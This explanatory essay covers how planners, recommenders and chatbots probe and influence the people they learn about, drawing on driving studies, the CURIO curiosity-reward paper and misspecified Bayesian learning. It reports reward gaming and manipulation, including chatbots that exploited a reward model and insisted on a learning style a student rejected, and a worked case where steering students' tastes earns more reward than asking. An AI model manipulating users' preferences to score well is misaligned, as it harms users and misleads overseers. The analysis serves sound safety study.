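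A collision rate near 15 per cent would be unacceptable on a real road. The simulated drivers also followed the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used to predict them, which made the planner's task easier. Each decision took about 0.48 seconds to compute, longer than the simulation's 0.2-second time step.

Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*, add a safety filter that takes over when a collision is imminent. They demonstrate the system on one-tenth-scale cars. In one comparison, a car that did not probe drove too cautiously to overtake, while a car that probed without accounting for the filter triggered emergency manoeuvres after near misses. The full method, which accounted for the filter, avoided both problems.

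Such a filter can work from what the other driver is physically able to do, so it still protects people when the car's beliefs about them are wrong. Limiting how much experimental content a recommender shows likewise protects users when its beliefs about them are wrong. But a filter needs a warning sign, such as a shrinking gap between two cars, and a recommender has no comparably direct way to measure that a user's preferences are about to shift.

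### What remains after removing the bonus

Removing any reward for information from a system's objective eliminates probes whose answers have no later use, like the one before the exit, but the system may still probe users to improve its later decisions. The recommender in the two-type model had no information bonus, yet it tested a user whenever it planned for ten or more periods.

One of the planners that Hu and Fisac used for comparison had no incentive for this second kind of probing. It observed drivers and updated its beliefs with the same inference method as their own planner, but when it compared plans, it assumed that it would learn nothing from future reactions. In the two-type model, a recommender built this way would withhold the item however long the horizon, as the one-step agent did. But in a trial where the driver's lane preference changed, the planner that ignored future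 learning caused a collision that the probing planner avoided.

*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) compares planners with and without an information reward. The table gives its results for 500 simulated lane merges per planner, with information measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Planner | Reward for information | Information gained (nats) | Successful merges | Collisions |
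|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-aware planner that does not probe | None | 0.078 | 85.6% | 3.2% |
| Hu and Fisac's method | None | 0.122 | 91.4% | 1.6% |
| Later version of Sadigh and colleagues' method | Yes | 0.188 | 86.6% | 3.0% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | Yes, fading as uncertainty falls | 0.581 | 94.6% | 1.2% |

Without any reward for information, Hu and Fisac's method gained more than 1.5 times as much information as the planner that does not probe. It gained less than the version of Sadigh and colleagues' method but succeeded more often, as expected if it probed only for useful information. The planners differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. For instance, Wang and colleagues' method widens its safety margin when it is uncertain about the driver, which may explain part of its success.

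Their method penalises the ambiguity that remains about the driver's trait,

ρ = σ² / (1 + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the estimate. They prove that, apart from errors in solving the planning problem, the most driving performance the car will sacrifice for information is λρ, where λ is the weight on the penalty. As the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, that limit falls from 0.5λ to 0.2λ, so the probing fades without a separate rule for stopping it.

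The proof assumes the driver's trait stays fixed during the encounter. If the trait could change, the variance could rise again, and the limit would rise with it. A system with this kind of reward might then keep probing a person if its probes kept changing that person's preferences.

### What a probe reveals and what it changes

The car and the recommender have a similar planning problem. Each is uncertain about something it cannot observe directly and can act on a person to see how they respond. The person need not know they are being tested.

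The car is learning the driver's current state, u in the recommender's notation, while the recommender mainly needs to learn the viewer's sensitivity, θ. The driver is already attentive or distracted before the car moves, and edging over mostly reveals which. But the viewer's behaviour contains no information about θ without some exposure. A direct test of sensitivity therefore always risks causing the change it measures, and it leaves the viewer's taste unchanged only if the viewer does not respond.

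Probing can also change a driver's state, since sharp braking may make a distracted driver look up. Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver's type stays fixed, but they acknowledge that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also uses a fixed model of the human and identifies this as an assumption to relax. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, extends the point to vehicles that talk to their own drivers. A vehicle that explains a manoeuvre or prepares someone to take the wheel influences the behaviour it then uses to infer that person's state.

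Cars and recommenders also have different incentives. A collision harms both the car and the driver, so a car that optimises only its own objective still has some reason to probe gently. A recommender may benefit when its probe shifts the user's taste. In that case, the limit on probing in Hu and Fisac's formula protects the user only if the objective penalises the shift enough.

Some planners deliberately combine learning with influence. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) gives a car one objective that rewards it both for reducing its uncertainty about a driver's intent and for steering the encounter towards a cooperative outcome. In 500 simulated runs of each scenario, the car succeeded in 96 per cent of lane merges and 94 per cent of intersection crossings, compared with 82 to 92 per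 cent and 78 to 88 per cent for three other planners.

In one of the merges, the car began with equal probabilities on aggressive, neutral and cooperative intent. After its first probe, aggressive intent became more likely. The belief then moved to neutral, and finally to cooperative as the driver gave way. The driver may have been cooperative from the start, or the car's movements may have persuaded the driver to yield. The belief update cannot distinguish the two because it has no term for a change of intent, so yielding under pressure would raise the probability of cooperative intent.

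This matters little if both cars get through safely. In a recommender, the same kind of update would record a taste the system had created as one it had discovered. A penalty calculated from that record would be too low, and zero if the system attributed the whole change to better knowledge of the user.

### Meeting the same person again

In most of these driving studies, the car plans for a single encounter, whereas a recommender may serve the same user every day. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, 2025) tested what happens when people meet the same self-driving car repeatedly. The car earned a reward for slowing the human driver down, and it assumed people would always respond to its manoeuvres in the same way.

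Forty-five people took part online and ten in a driving simulator, with 36 encounters each. By the end, the online participants passed the car more often, and those in the simulator got further along the road. The simulator group had practised to an expert level beforehand, so their progress probably wasn't just better driving. They had learned to anticipate the car and avoid its manoeuvres.

If people's responses change with experience, test results go out of date. Suppose a user's type in the two-type model is redrawn every 20 periods. Testing after each redraw is worth −4 + 0.5 × 19 = 5.5, so the agent tests the same user five times over 100 periods. The total expected penalty from testing therefore rises from 5 to 25.

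Sagheb and colleagues' own method models both the driver's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and the rules by which that strategy responds to the car. The strategy is comparable to u and the rules to θ, except that the rules can also change. The car updates its beliefs about both and plans ahead, as in Hu and Fisac's problem.

Twenty people then each drove through 180 encounters, 60 with each of three controllers. They made less progress against the new controller than against either of the others, one of which added random noise to the car's movements. They also found the new controller's car harder to predict and reported changing their own driving more in response.

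A simpler version of the method deliberately makes the robot unpredictable. In a study with 11 people, a drone repeatedly crossed the path of someone walking through a room. Its objective included a bonus for keeping the person unsure of what it was trying to do, measured by the entropy of the person's beliefs. The drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Over 25 crossings with each controller, it spent less time backing away than a drone that used a fixed model of people.

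In the driving study, participants earned points for making progress, while the car earned its reward by slowing them down. The car therefore used what it learned about how people adapt to work against their goals. Calculating a recommender's penalty requires the same kind of knowledge, because it involves predicting how users will change. If the penalty is too small, the recommender could use those predictions to preserve its influence.

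## A chatbot rewarded for learning about its user

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a chatbot a reward similar to the information bonus that Sadigh and colleagues gave their car. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, they train a language model to find out what kind of person it is talking to, and reward it at each turn for predicting this better, a method they call CURIO. The model mostly probes by asking questions, which is much milder than braking in front of somebody's car, but a chatbot can also make a person easier to predict by changing them.

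### A conversation with a hidden type

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns from people's judgments which replies they prefer, and the chatbot then learns to score well on it. When the training covers whole conversations, the chatbot usually gets a score only at the end. Wan and colleagues argue that this gives it little guidance about which early turns helped. They also argue that if most users in the training data are alike, the chatbot can score well by suiting the majority and never learning about anyone else.

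Wan and colleagues give each user a hidden type, such as a student who learns best from stories or one who prefers hands-on activities. The type affects how the user replies and how the user would rate the conversation. Because this part of the state is hidden, the conversation is a partially observable Markov decision process. The type corresponds to u in the recommender's notation, which is what the person wants now. They assume it stays fixed throughout the conversation, so their model has no sensitivity θ.

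The belief b_t gives the probability of each type after t turns. Bayes' rule would update each belief b to the next one, b_next, as it did for the car's belief about the driver. In practice, a second language model, the "user model", reads the conversation and outputs the probabilities directly, with no guarantee that they follow Bayes' rule.

Suppose a tutor starts with even odds on the two types and asks how the student prefers to learn. Students of either type name their own style with probability 0.9. After the reply, the belief in the style they named is 0.9, so the average probability on the true type u* is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The extra reward for a turn is the improvement in this accuracy,

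b_next(u*) − b(u*),

which averages 0.32 for the question. A second, equally reliable question would earn only about 0.07, so the reward for asking soon runs down.

Wan and colleagues also try rewards based on the logarithm of the accuracy and on the entropy of the belief. The entropy reward increases with certainty, as the car's bonus did, and does not require anyone to know the true type. A designer can reward either the change since the last turn or the level reached at each turn.

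### Exercise advice and tutoring

In the first experiment, the chatbot acts as a health adviser. It talks to a simulated user for several turns and then recommends an exercise strategy, earning the task reward only if the strategy is right for that user's profile. A model that had only imitated example conversations succeeded 54 per cent of the time. Ordinary multi-turn RLHF raised this to 68.5 per cent, and CURIO raised it to 87.5 per cent, with 60 per cent fewer failures than RLHF. Silva, in *deepmind curio*, a blog post on the paper, attributes the best result to the change-in-accuracy version and reports about 84 per cent for the entropy version.

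Wan and colleagues think the RLHF baseline memorised which strategies went with which superficial details in training, which would explain why it did worse with new users. CURIO's chatbots learned to ask questions that distinguish between types of user. The task suits the method well because identifying the user is most of the adviser's job.

The second experiment uses simulated lessons, where knowing the student's learning style helps but teaching is the main aim. Gemini, Google's language model, compared pairs of conversations on personalisation and general quality. Every accuracy-based bonus significantly improved personalisation. Quality often fell, though less when the bonus was for the change in accuracy rather than accuracy itself. The bonus for the change in log accuracy led to significantly higher quality than the baseline and all the other bonuses.

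Some chatbots found other ways to score well. The baseline, which had no curiosity reward, settled on a teaching style it called "role-playing video", which was not one of the true learning styles but earned a high score from a reward model that ignored the student's type. Chatbots trained with entropy rewards did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. In one case, the student asked for stories and the chatbot insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and attribute it to the chatbot causing the user model to classify every student as the same type.

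A small calculation shows why certainty is a poor thing to reward. Suppose the tutor doesn't ask the question and instead says that hands-on activities are the best way to learn. Students of both types politely agree. Because both types agree equally often, their replies are no evidence about their type, but a user model that treats the replies as sincere assigns probability 0.9 to "hands-on". The table gives the average reward over equal numbers of the two types, with entropy and logarithms in bits.

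| Reward for one turn | Open question | Leading remark |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 0.32 | 0 |
| Change in log accuracy | 0.53 | −0.74 |
| Fall in entropy | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The entropy reward is the same for asking as for telling. The accuracy reward for the remark is zero on average, because its gains with hands-on learners cancel its losses with story learners. The log accuracy reward for the remark is negative on average, because a confident mistake lowers the score by 2.32 and a confident success raises it by only 0.85. This may be partly why log accuracy produced the best lessons.

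### The theorem behind the bonus

A bonus for learning could change what the chatbot is trying to achieve. To avoid this, Wan and colleagues rely on a theorem about *potential-based reward shaping*. Let φ be a function of the belief, called the potential, and let γ be the discount factor. If the bonus for each turn is

γφ(b_next) − φ(b),

then the policies that are optimal with the bonus are exactly those that were optimal without it. The reason is that the intermediate terms cancel when the bonuses are added up. Over a conversation of T turns the discounted total is

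γ^T φ(b_T) − φ(b_0).

The chatbot cannot affect φ(b_0), which depends on the belief before the conversation starts. The theorem therefore needs the following conditions:

1. The bonus has exactly this form, with the same γ as the chatbot's objective.
2. The potential depends on the state or belief alone, and the function stays the same throughout training.
3. The final term vanishes or is equal for every policy. It vanishes if the process goes on forever with γ below 1 and φ is bounded, or if the designer sets φ to zero when the conversation ends.

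The changes in accuracy, log accuracy and entropy can all take this form. Accuracy depends on the true type, but this is harmless because the type is part of the hidden state. Log accuracy is bounded only if the user model never assigns the true type a probability of zero. All three also require the user model to stay frozen while the chatbot trains.

Rewarding the tutor for its level of accuracy does not satisfy the first condition. If the tutor asks its question straight away and then stays at 0.82 accuracy, this reward totals about 2.5 over three turns and 8.2 over ten. When the lesson is worth 1, the tutor does better by prolonging the conversation. A reward for the change in accuracy totals 0.32 whether the conversation lasts three turns or ten.

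The third condition is easy to miss because real conversations end. Suppose a student only wants the date of an exam, so a question about learning styles is as useless as the car's probe just before its exit. A tutor that asks it anyway finishes with an average accuracy of 0.82 instead of 0.5, and with no discounting it keeps the difference of 0.32 as reward. A designer can fix this by deducting the final potential on the last turn. Without that deduction, even a reward for change alters the optimal policy.

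The theorem also covers only optimal policies, which training may never reach. CURIO's success depends on training falling short of the optimum, because a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can raise the success rate only by making a good policy easier to find. Such a bonus can also make a manipulative policy easier to find. If the task reward already favours changing people, a correctly shaped bonus does not remove that control incentive.

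### When the student's type can change

The following example is an inference from the formulas, not a result of the paper. Suppose the tutor can change the student's type, and half the students are story learners and half are hands-on learners. Instead of asking a question, the tutor spends one turn praising hands-on work and setting an enjoyable task. Nine in ten story learners then prefer hands-on activities for the rest of the lesson, and the hands-on learners don't change.

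After the push, 95 per cent of students prefer hands-on activities. A user model that accounts for this assigns "hands-on" a probability of 0.95 for every student, which gives an average accuracy of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The push earns 0.405, compared with 0.32 for the question. It also earns more under the entropy and log-accuracy rewards, at 0.71 against 0.53. The push earns these higher rewards even though the user model's beliefs about the students' present types are correct. The push and the question earn the same reward when the push converts 80 per cent of story learners.

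But the tutor has learned nothing about the students as they were when it met them. The same belief has an average accuracy of 0.5 when scored against their original types, and it receives no bonus. All the improvement comes from steering, in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense.

Whether the accuracy reward protects the student therefore depends on when the designer records the student's true type. In the simulations, the profile existed before the conversation, so a tutor that changed a story learner's preference would have lost accuracy. Real students do not arrive with a profile. A designer might ask them after the lesson which style suited them, but by then the tutor may have changed the answer. Recording the type before the lesson is a simple rule against steering what the system learns, but it would also mark the tutor wrong for concluding that a student enjoys experiments if the student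 only discovered this during the lesson.

Dropping the curiosity reward does not solve the problem either. A tutor that asks teaches 90 per cent of students in the style they prefer, and one that pushes does so for 95 per cent, so the task reward also favours pushing. If a well-matched lesson is worth 1, pushing gains 0.05 from better matching and 0.085 from the larger accuracy bonus. It converts 45 per cent of all students, so a penalty of more than 0.30 per conversion would make asking more rewarding. But a user model that assumes fixed types, as the car's belief update does, would detect no conversions, so the penalty would be zero.

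### Training people to fit the model

In the example, the tutor makes students predictable as a side effect of its reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers more predictable on purpose. RLHF needs a preference model, which serves the same purpose as the choice model in Carroll and colleagues' recommender. Both models mislead if people choose by a different rule. Researchers usually respond by looking for a better rule, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow the rule the algorithm assumes.

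Their participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. According to the "partial return" rule, people prefer the path with more points so far. According to the "regret" rule, they prefer the path that reflects better decisions. In both cases the chance of choosing the first path is

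1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the paths' scores under the rule.

For example, one path goes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, scoring −1. The other goes three moves straight towards the destination, scoring −3. Partial return predicts that 88 per cent of people will choose the path with the coins. The regret rule compares the best final score still possible after each path. If there are no other coins to collect, the direct path is ahead by 4 points, and the rule predicts that only 2 per cent will choose the coins. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will badly misjudge what people want.

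Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions. In the first, they displayed each path's score under the chosen rule, without telling people to use it. In the second, they taught people to calculate the score and use it to choose. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the intervention had no effect.

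| Intervention | Rule | People (intervention / control) | Did answers fit the rule better? | Reward function learned from the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed scores | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Displayed scores | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
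| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No difference | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly, p < 0.05 | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Better |

Training and displaying scores both brought people's answers close to the chosen rule. The new wording had a small effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, neither new question significantly moved answers towards its intended rule, and one moved them significantly towards the other rule. A designer who rewords a question may therefore influence people in an unintended direction.

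Training people to follow partial return made their answers easier to predict but made the learned reward function worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering a unique reward function from such choices. Many of the trained participants also had doubts about the rule, even though they gave the answers they had learned to give. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 among those who learned the regret rule.

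In the paper, the researchers taught every participant the same points system and did not try to change anyone's own tastes, so the results show only that people's reports are easy to influence. A chatbot's user model is based only on such reports, so the chatbot's reward can rise whether the student's taste has changed or the student has merely learned what to say.

### Asking and pushing

There is still a strong case for letting a chatbot ask questions. In the tutoring example, one question raises the share of well-matched lessons from 50 to 90 per cent, and the student who answers is the one who benefits. This is fairer than the recommender's test with nine users and two periods, where one person bore the expected loss and the others shared the gain. The student can also see that the tutor is asking, and can decline to answer or later correct a misunderstanding. A chatbot that never asks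 tends to favour the majority by giving everyone what suits most people. For example, an exercise adviser that doesn't ask about injuries may harm a user with a bad knee.

Even a neutral question can affect the answer, but the wording experiments suggest the effect is often small. That evidence is limited because it comes from groups of nine or ten people comparing routes in a game.

A question pushes users to the extent that it draws the same answer from people with different preferences. Suppose the tutor says that most students love hands-on activities and asks whether this student does too, and that 95 per cent of hands-on learners and 60 per cent of story learners say yes. A "yes" then raises the probability of "hands-on" only from 50 to 61 per cent. If the user model is correct and learning styles are fixed, the tutor earns an average of 0.09 from the question instead of 0.32. Designers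 could measure how much a question pushes users before release by recording volunteers' learning styles and then checking how well their answers distinguish those styles.

How the chatbot responds to an unwelcome answer also matters. When the tutor carried on with hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories, it was no longer trying to learn anything. A tutor that says "Try this activity and tell me whether you like it" is doing more than asking a question, because trying the activity may create the taste the tutor is asking about. The student can refuse, but can hardly judge beforehand how much the activity will change their tastes.

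### Practising on simulated people

All of CURIO's conversations were with simulated users, so its chatbots' manipulation didn't affect any real students. The designers discovered the controlling behaviour, traced it to the entropy reward and found rewards that avoided it. If they had started with real students, some would have had weeks of hands-on activities they didn't want.

Evidence on how well language models stand in for people is mixed. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants over several turns. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that few studies had directly compared the behaviour of simulated and human users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of agents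 that use software tools to carry out users' requests. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style, and rarely frustrated or unclear. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people, and the simulated users' feedback was uniformly more positive.

These findings can be compatible. A simulator that overrates every assistant equally would still rank them correctly, but excessive agreement probably favours assistants that push. Silva makes a similar observation about CURIO, where the simulated user tended to agree with whatever the chatbot suggested. Suppose praise for hands-on work converts 90 per cent of simulated story learners but only 30 per cent of real ones. In simulation, the pushing tutor matches 95 per cent of students and the asking tutor 90 per cent, but the pushing tutor matches only 65 per cent of real students. A developer who relied on the simulation would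 release the worse tutor, which would also shift the preferences of 15 per cent of its students.

Simulated people may also vary too little to make asking them questions worthwhile. According to *UXBench Pro* (2026), their profiles are typically hand-written or coarse, rather than stable, detailed and inferred from real interactions, and simulators built for one kind of task transfer poorly to open-ended conversation. A chatbot that learns to sort users into two simple types may struggle to choose useful questions for a student who likes stories in history and experiments in chemistry.

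The more basic limit is that simulation can't measure how much a chatbot's words would change real people's preferences. If the simulated student's profile is fixed, the measured preference shift is zero whatever the tutor does. If the profile can change, either the designers chose how easily it changes or the language model improvised it. Practice in simulation can still teach a chatbot to find out what people want, but measuring its influence on them requires real people, such as consenting volunteers in a trial.

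Designers could still use simulation to look for dangerous behaviour. They could give simulated students a range of sensitivities, from immovable to very impressionable, and check at what point a chatbot stops asking questions and starts pressuring them. In the example above, the switch comes at a conversion rate of 80 per cent, and a designer could reject any reward that makes it happen at a much lower rate. The check works only for the kinds of change that the designers thought to simulate, so it could miss a student who resents the pressure and turns against hands-on work altogether.

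## When the true pattern of change is missing from the agent's beliefs

An agent's beliefs, like a simulation, cover only the kinds of change that its designers thought of. The agent in the two-type model allowed only for users who never shift and users who shift at every showing. A real viewer might instead watch dozens of true-crime episodes with no effect and then begin to find ordinary dramas dull. The agent's hypotheses are then misspecified, and the penalty averaged over them doesn't account for this delayed shift.

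### A user who changes late

Suppose the item has no effect on a user until they have seen it a certain number of times, after which every further showing shifts their preferences. The agent still considers only "stable" and "pliable". It starts with even odds and treats each reading as 80 per cent accurate, so a "shift" reading multiplies the odds of "pliable" by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a "no shift" reading divides them by 4. When those odds are above 1 to 9, the expected penalty for showing the item exceeds the earnings. The starting odds are above that limit, so, as before, the agent first needs two "no shift" readings, which bring the odds down to 1 to 16. After that, it stops showing the item if the odds rise above 1 to 9.

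For simplicity, let every reading be correct. After n harmless showings and m harmful ones, the odds of "pliable" are

4^m / 4^n = 4^(m − n).

After 5 harmless showings, the odds are 1 to 1,024. Three contrary readings raise them to 1 to 16, which is still below the limit. A fourth raises them to 1 to 4, and the agent stops. After 50 harmless showings, the agent needs 49 contrary readings to stop.

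| Harmless showings | Odds of "pliable" after them | Contrary readings needed to stop | Penalty incurred by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 16 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 to 1,024 | 4 | 40 |
| 50 | about 1 to 10³⁰ | 49 | 490 |

The early showings made the agent surer of the wrong answer. If ten harmful showings follow the 50 harmless ones, the agent still puts the odds of "pliable" at about 1 to 10²⁴. Anyone reading the record would notice the change, but the agent can't represent it, because under each of its hypotheses the effect of a showing stays the same over time. It therefore counts every early reading as evidence about the later showings.

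Noise in the readings hardly changes how many harmful showings occur before the agent stops. If one reading in five really is wrong, 50 harmless showings leave an average surplus of 30 "no shift" readings, and each harmful showing reduces the surplus by 0.6 on average. The agent then stops after about 48 harmful showings.

A larger population does not help either. If a million users share the late pattern and see the item at the same rate, the agent collects 50 million reassuring readings before anyone shifts. It then needs almost as many contrary readings to outweigh them. Collecting those takes another 50 periods and shifts every user 50 times.

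Adding the missing pattern to the agent's beliefs lets it stop much sooner. If the agent gives 1 per cent of its prior to late change, split evenly over 100 possible starting points, and divides the rest equally between "stable" and "pliable", the prior odds of the true starting point relative to "stable" are 1 to 4,950. Readings from the harmless showings are equally likely under both hypotheses, so they leave those odds unchanged. Once the shifts begin, five contrary readings raise the odds to about 1 to 5, and the agent stops after 5 harmful showings instead of 49. It still could not have predicted the change, because nothing in the first 50 readings distinguishes a user who is about to change from one who never will.

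### The closest wrong answer

The statistician Robert Berk described in 1966 what happens to a Bayesian whose hypotheses all are wrong. If the data come from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, summarise the result. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over data from the true source, of

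log(true probability of the observation / probability under the hypothesis).

Divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the readings, so the hypothesis with the lowest divergence can still badly misjudge the harm. Suppose a user shifts at random, on average at one showing in three. If readings are 80 per cent accurate, 40 per cent of them will be "shift". "Stable" predicts 20 per cent and "pliable" predicts 80 per cent, which gives divergences of 0.10 and 0.38, so the posterior settles on "stable". After 100 typical readings, the odds of "pliable" are about 1 to a trillion, and the agent calculates a penalty near zero. The true average penalty is 3.3 per showing, while each showing earns 1.

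The same happens to any user who shifts in 10 to 50 per cent of showings. Above 10 per cent, the item does more harm than good by the agent's own objective, but "pliable" is the closer hypothesis only above 50 per cent.

At exactly 50 per cent, the two hypotheses are equally close to the truth and the posterior never settles. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which the true source is a fair coin and the hypotheses are two coins with opposite biases. The log of the odds follows a random walk, so the probability of each hypothesis comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 infinitely often. An agent in this position would be confident for long stretches that the user was stable, and for other long stretches of the opposite.

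### Data that the agent chooses

Berk's result assumes that the data arrive whatever the observer does. A recommender sees responses only to what it shows, so its choices affect which hypothesis looks closest. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the measure to this case by weighting each action by how often the agent takes it:

K(σ, θ) = Σ_a σ(a) · E[log(true probability of the response to a / probability under θ)],

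where σ(a) is the share of the time the agent takes action a, and θ is a hypothesis. An action that the agent never takes has zero weight, so a hypothesis can be completely wrong about it without looking any less close. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's actions are best given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best fit to the data those actions produce. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at such a point. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, prove a stricter version that holds however far ahead the agent plans: if it settles on one action, that action must be best under every hypothesis that fits the resulting data equally well.

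One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Performances vary by luck, so students usually do better after a bad performance and worse after a good one, whatever the instructor says. The instructor overlooks this, concludes that criticism works and praise backfires, and becomes too critical.

A recommender can misjudge a viewer's sensitivity in the same way. Suppose a viewer's interest in true crime varies from day to day around a fixed level, with a standard deviation of 1, and the service shows an episode only on days when interest is above that level. Interest on those days averages 0.8 above that level, then falls back the next day. If each episode adds 0.3 to the next day's interest, the service observes an average fall of 0.5 and concludes that episodes reduce this viewer's interest. If it waits for days when interest is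 more than 1 above that level, the average is 1.5 and the observed fall grows to 1.2. The two estimates differ only because the service changed its rule for choosing when to show an episode.

A far-sighted agent with correct hypotheses tests until it knows enough and then stops, but it may never stop if its hypotheses are wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues (2017) describe a seller who can set a low, middle or high price and considers two hypotheses about demand, one favouring the high price and the other the low price. Under either hypothesis, the favoured price earns 1, the middle price earns 0 and the opposite price earns −3. In reality, the high and low prices both earn −1.3 and the middle price earns −0.3. When the seller tries the high price, the result is closer to −3 than to 1, so it counts in favour of the low price. The seller then tries the low price and also earns −1.3, which counts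 in favour of the high price.

An impatient seller ends up at the middle price, where it learns nothing more because the two hypotheses predict the same result. A sufficiently patient seller switches between high and low prices forever, earning 1 less each time than it would at the middle price, because it always expects a large gain from finding out which hypothesis is true. So a long horizon, which justified a single test in the two-type model, can justify endless testing when the hypotheses are wrong.

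In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) find similar behaviour in Thompson sampling, a widely used method that draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. They give a complete account of the case with two hypotheses and two actions, and apply it to a firm that misjudges how strongly its customers respond to price. To put numbers on their example, suppose true demand is 15 − 2p at price p. The firm's optimistic hypothesis is that demand is 12 − p, which makes the best price 6, and its pessimistic one is 8 − p, which makes it 4.

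| Price charged | Optimistic prediction | Pessimistic prediction | True demand | Hypothesis that gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, best if the optimistic hypothesis is true | 6 | 2 | 3 | Pessimistic |
| 4, best if the pessimistic hypothesis is true | 8 | 4 | 7 | Optimistic |

Each price produces evidence for the other hypothesis, so the firm alternates between them indefinitely, even though a price of 4 brings in 28 per period and a price of 6 brings in only 18. A firm that overestimates its customers' response cannot fall into this cycle, but it may settle permanently on one price, because each price can produce data that support it. Whether the firm settles on the better price then depends on early luck.

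Both outcomes are bad for people whose preferences respond to what they see. In the cycle, a service would keep switching its users between feeds for as long as it ran. In the lock-in, it would stop testing while it still had a false belief about what its feed does to them.

### Designing tests with a wrong model

An agent that picks the most informative test relies on its model twice, to choose the test and to interpret the result. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, study what this does to Bayesian experimental design, the standard method for choosing tests by how much information they should yield. In the simplest of their three tasks, the truth is a curve,

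y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² + noise,

and the model is a straight line.

For example, suppose an agent assumes a straight-line relationship between a viewer's taste and the number of true-crime episodes they watch in a week, from 0 to 4. The most informative tests for fitting a straight line are at the extremes. But taste averages 1 at both 0 and 4 episodes, so the agent fits a flat line at 1 and wrongly concludes that episodes have no effect. Two episodes raise the taste to 3, but further tests at the extremes only make the agent more certain of its conclusion. The flat line's average squared error over the whole range is 2.1. A line fitted to tests spread evenly over the range would also be flat, but at a height of 2.3, and its average squared error would be only 0.36.

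Tang and colleagues divide prediction error into three parts. The first is the gap between the truth and the best prediction the model could make, which no data can remove. The second is the gap between that best prediction and what the model has learned so far. The third depends on whether the first two reinforce or offset each other. Their method therefore favours tests that are informative, resemble the cases the model will later face, and are likely to make the errors offset. When the model was wrong, their method led to better predictions than both random tests and the standard design in all three tasks, two of which were locating the source of a sound and timing blood samples after a dose of medicine. In the sound task, predictions from the standard design became slightly worse under the wrong model.

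In the sound and medicine tasks, the most accurate method chose the least representative tests. Tang and colleagues credit its success to errors offsetting one another, so resemblance to later cases was not the whole explanation. Resemblance matters a great deal for the late-changing user, though. In the two-type model, the smallest conclusive test is a single showing, which is very unlike the hundred showings the agent then uses it to justify.

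Other recent methods make the design more robust in different ways. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) deals with outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, neither of which is the problem with the late-changing user. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) criticises recent robust methods as ad hoc. In its approach, the designer picks the experiment that does best under the most damaging form of error.

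### Good predictions and wrong preferences

In all these cases the agent predicts something badly, so more data or a better model might expose the error. The "heroin model", a thought experiment about learning human preferences, removes that hope. A system can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone, and it then observes whether the person seeks out the drug or avoids it. It begins with a sensible prior, giving 45 per cent to a mild dislike of heroin, 45 per cent to a strong dislike and 10 per cent to everything else. Forcing heroin scores −1 under a mild dislike and −2 under a strong one. Even if the remaining 10 per cent all went to a strong liking, which scores 2, the expected score would be

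0.45 × (−1) + 0.45 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15.

The system leaves the person alone.

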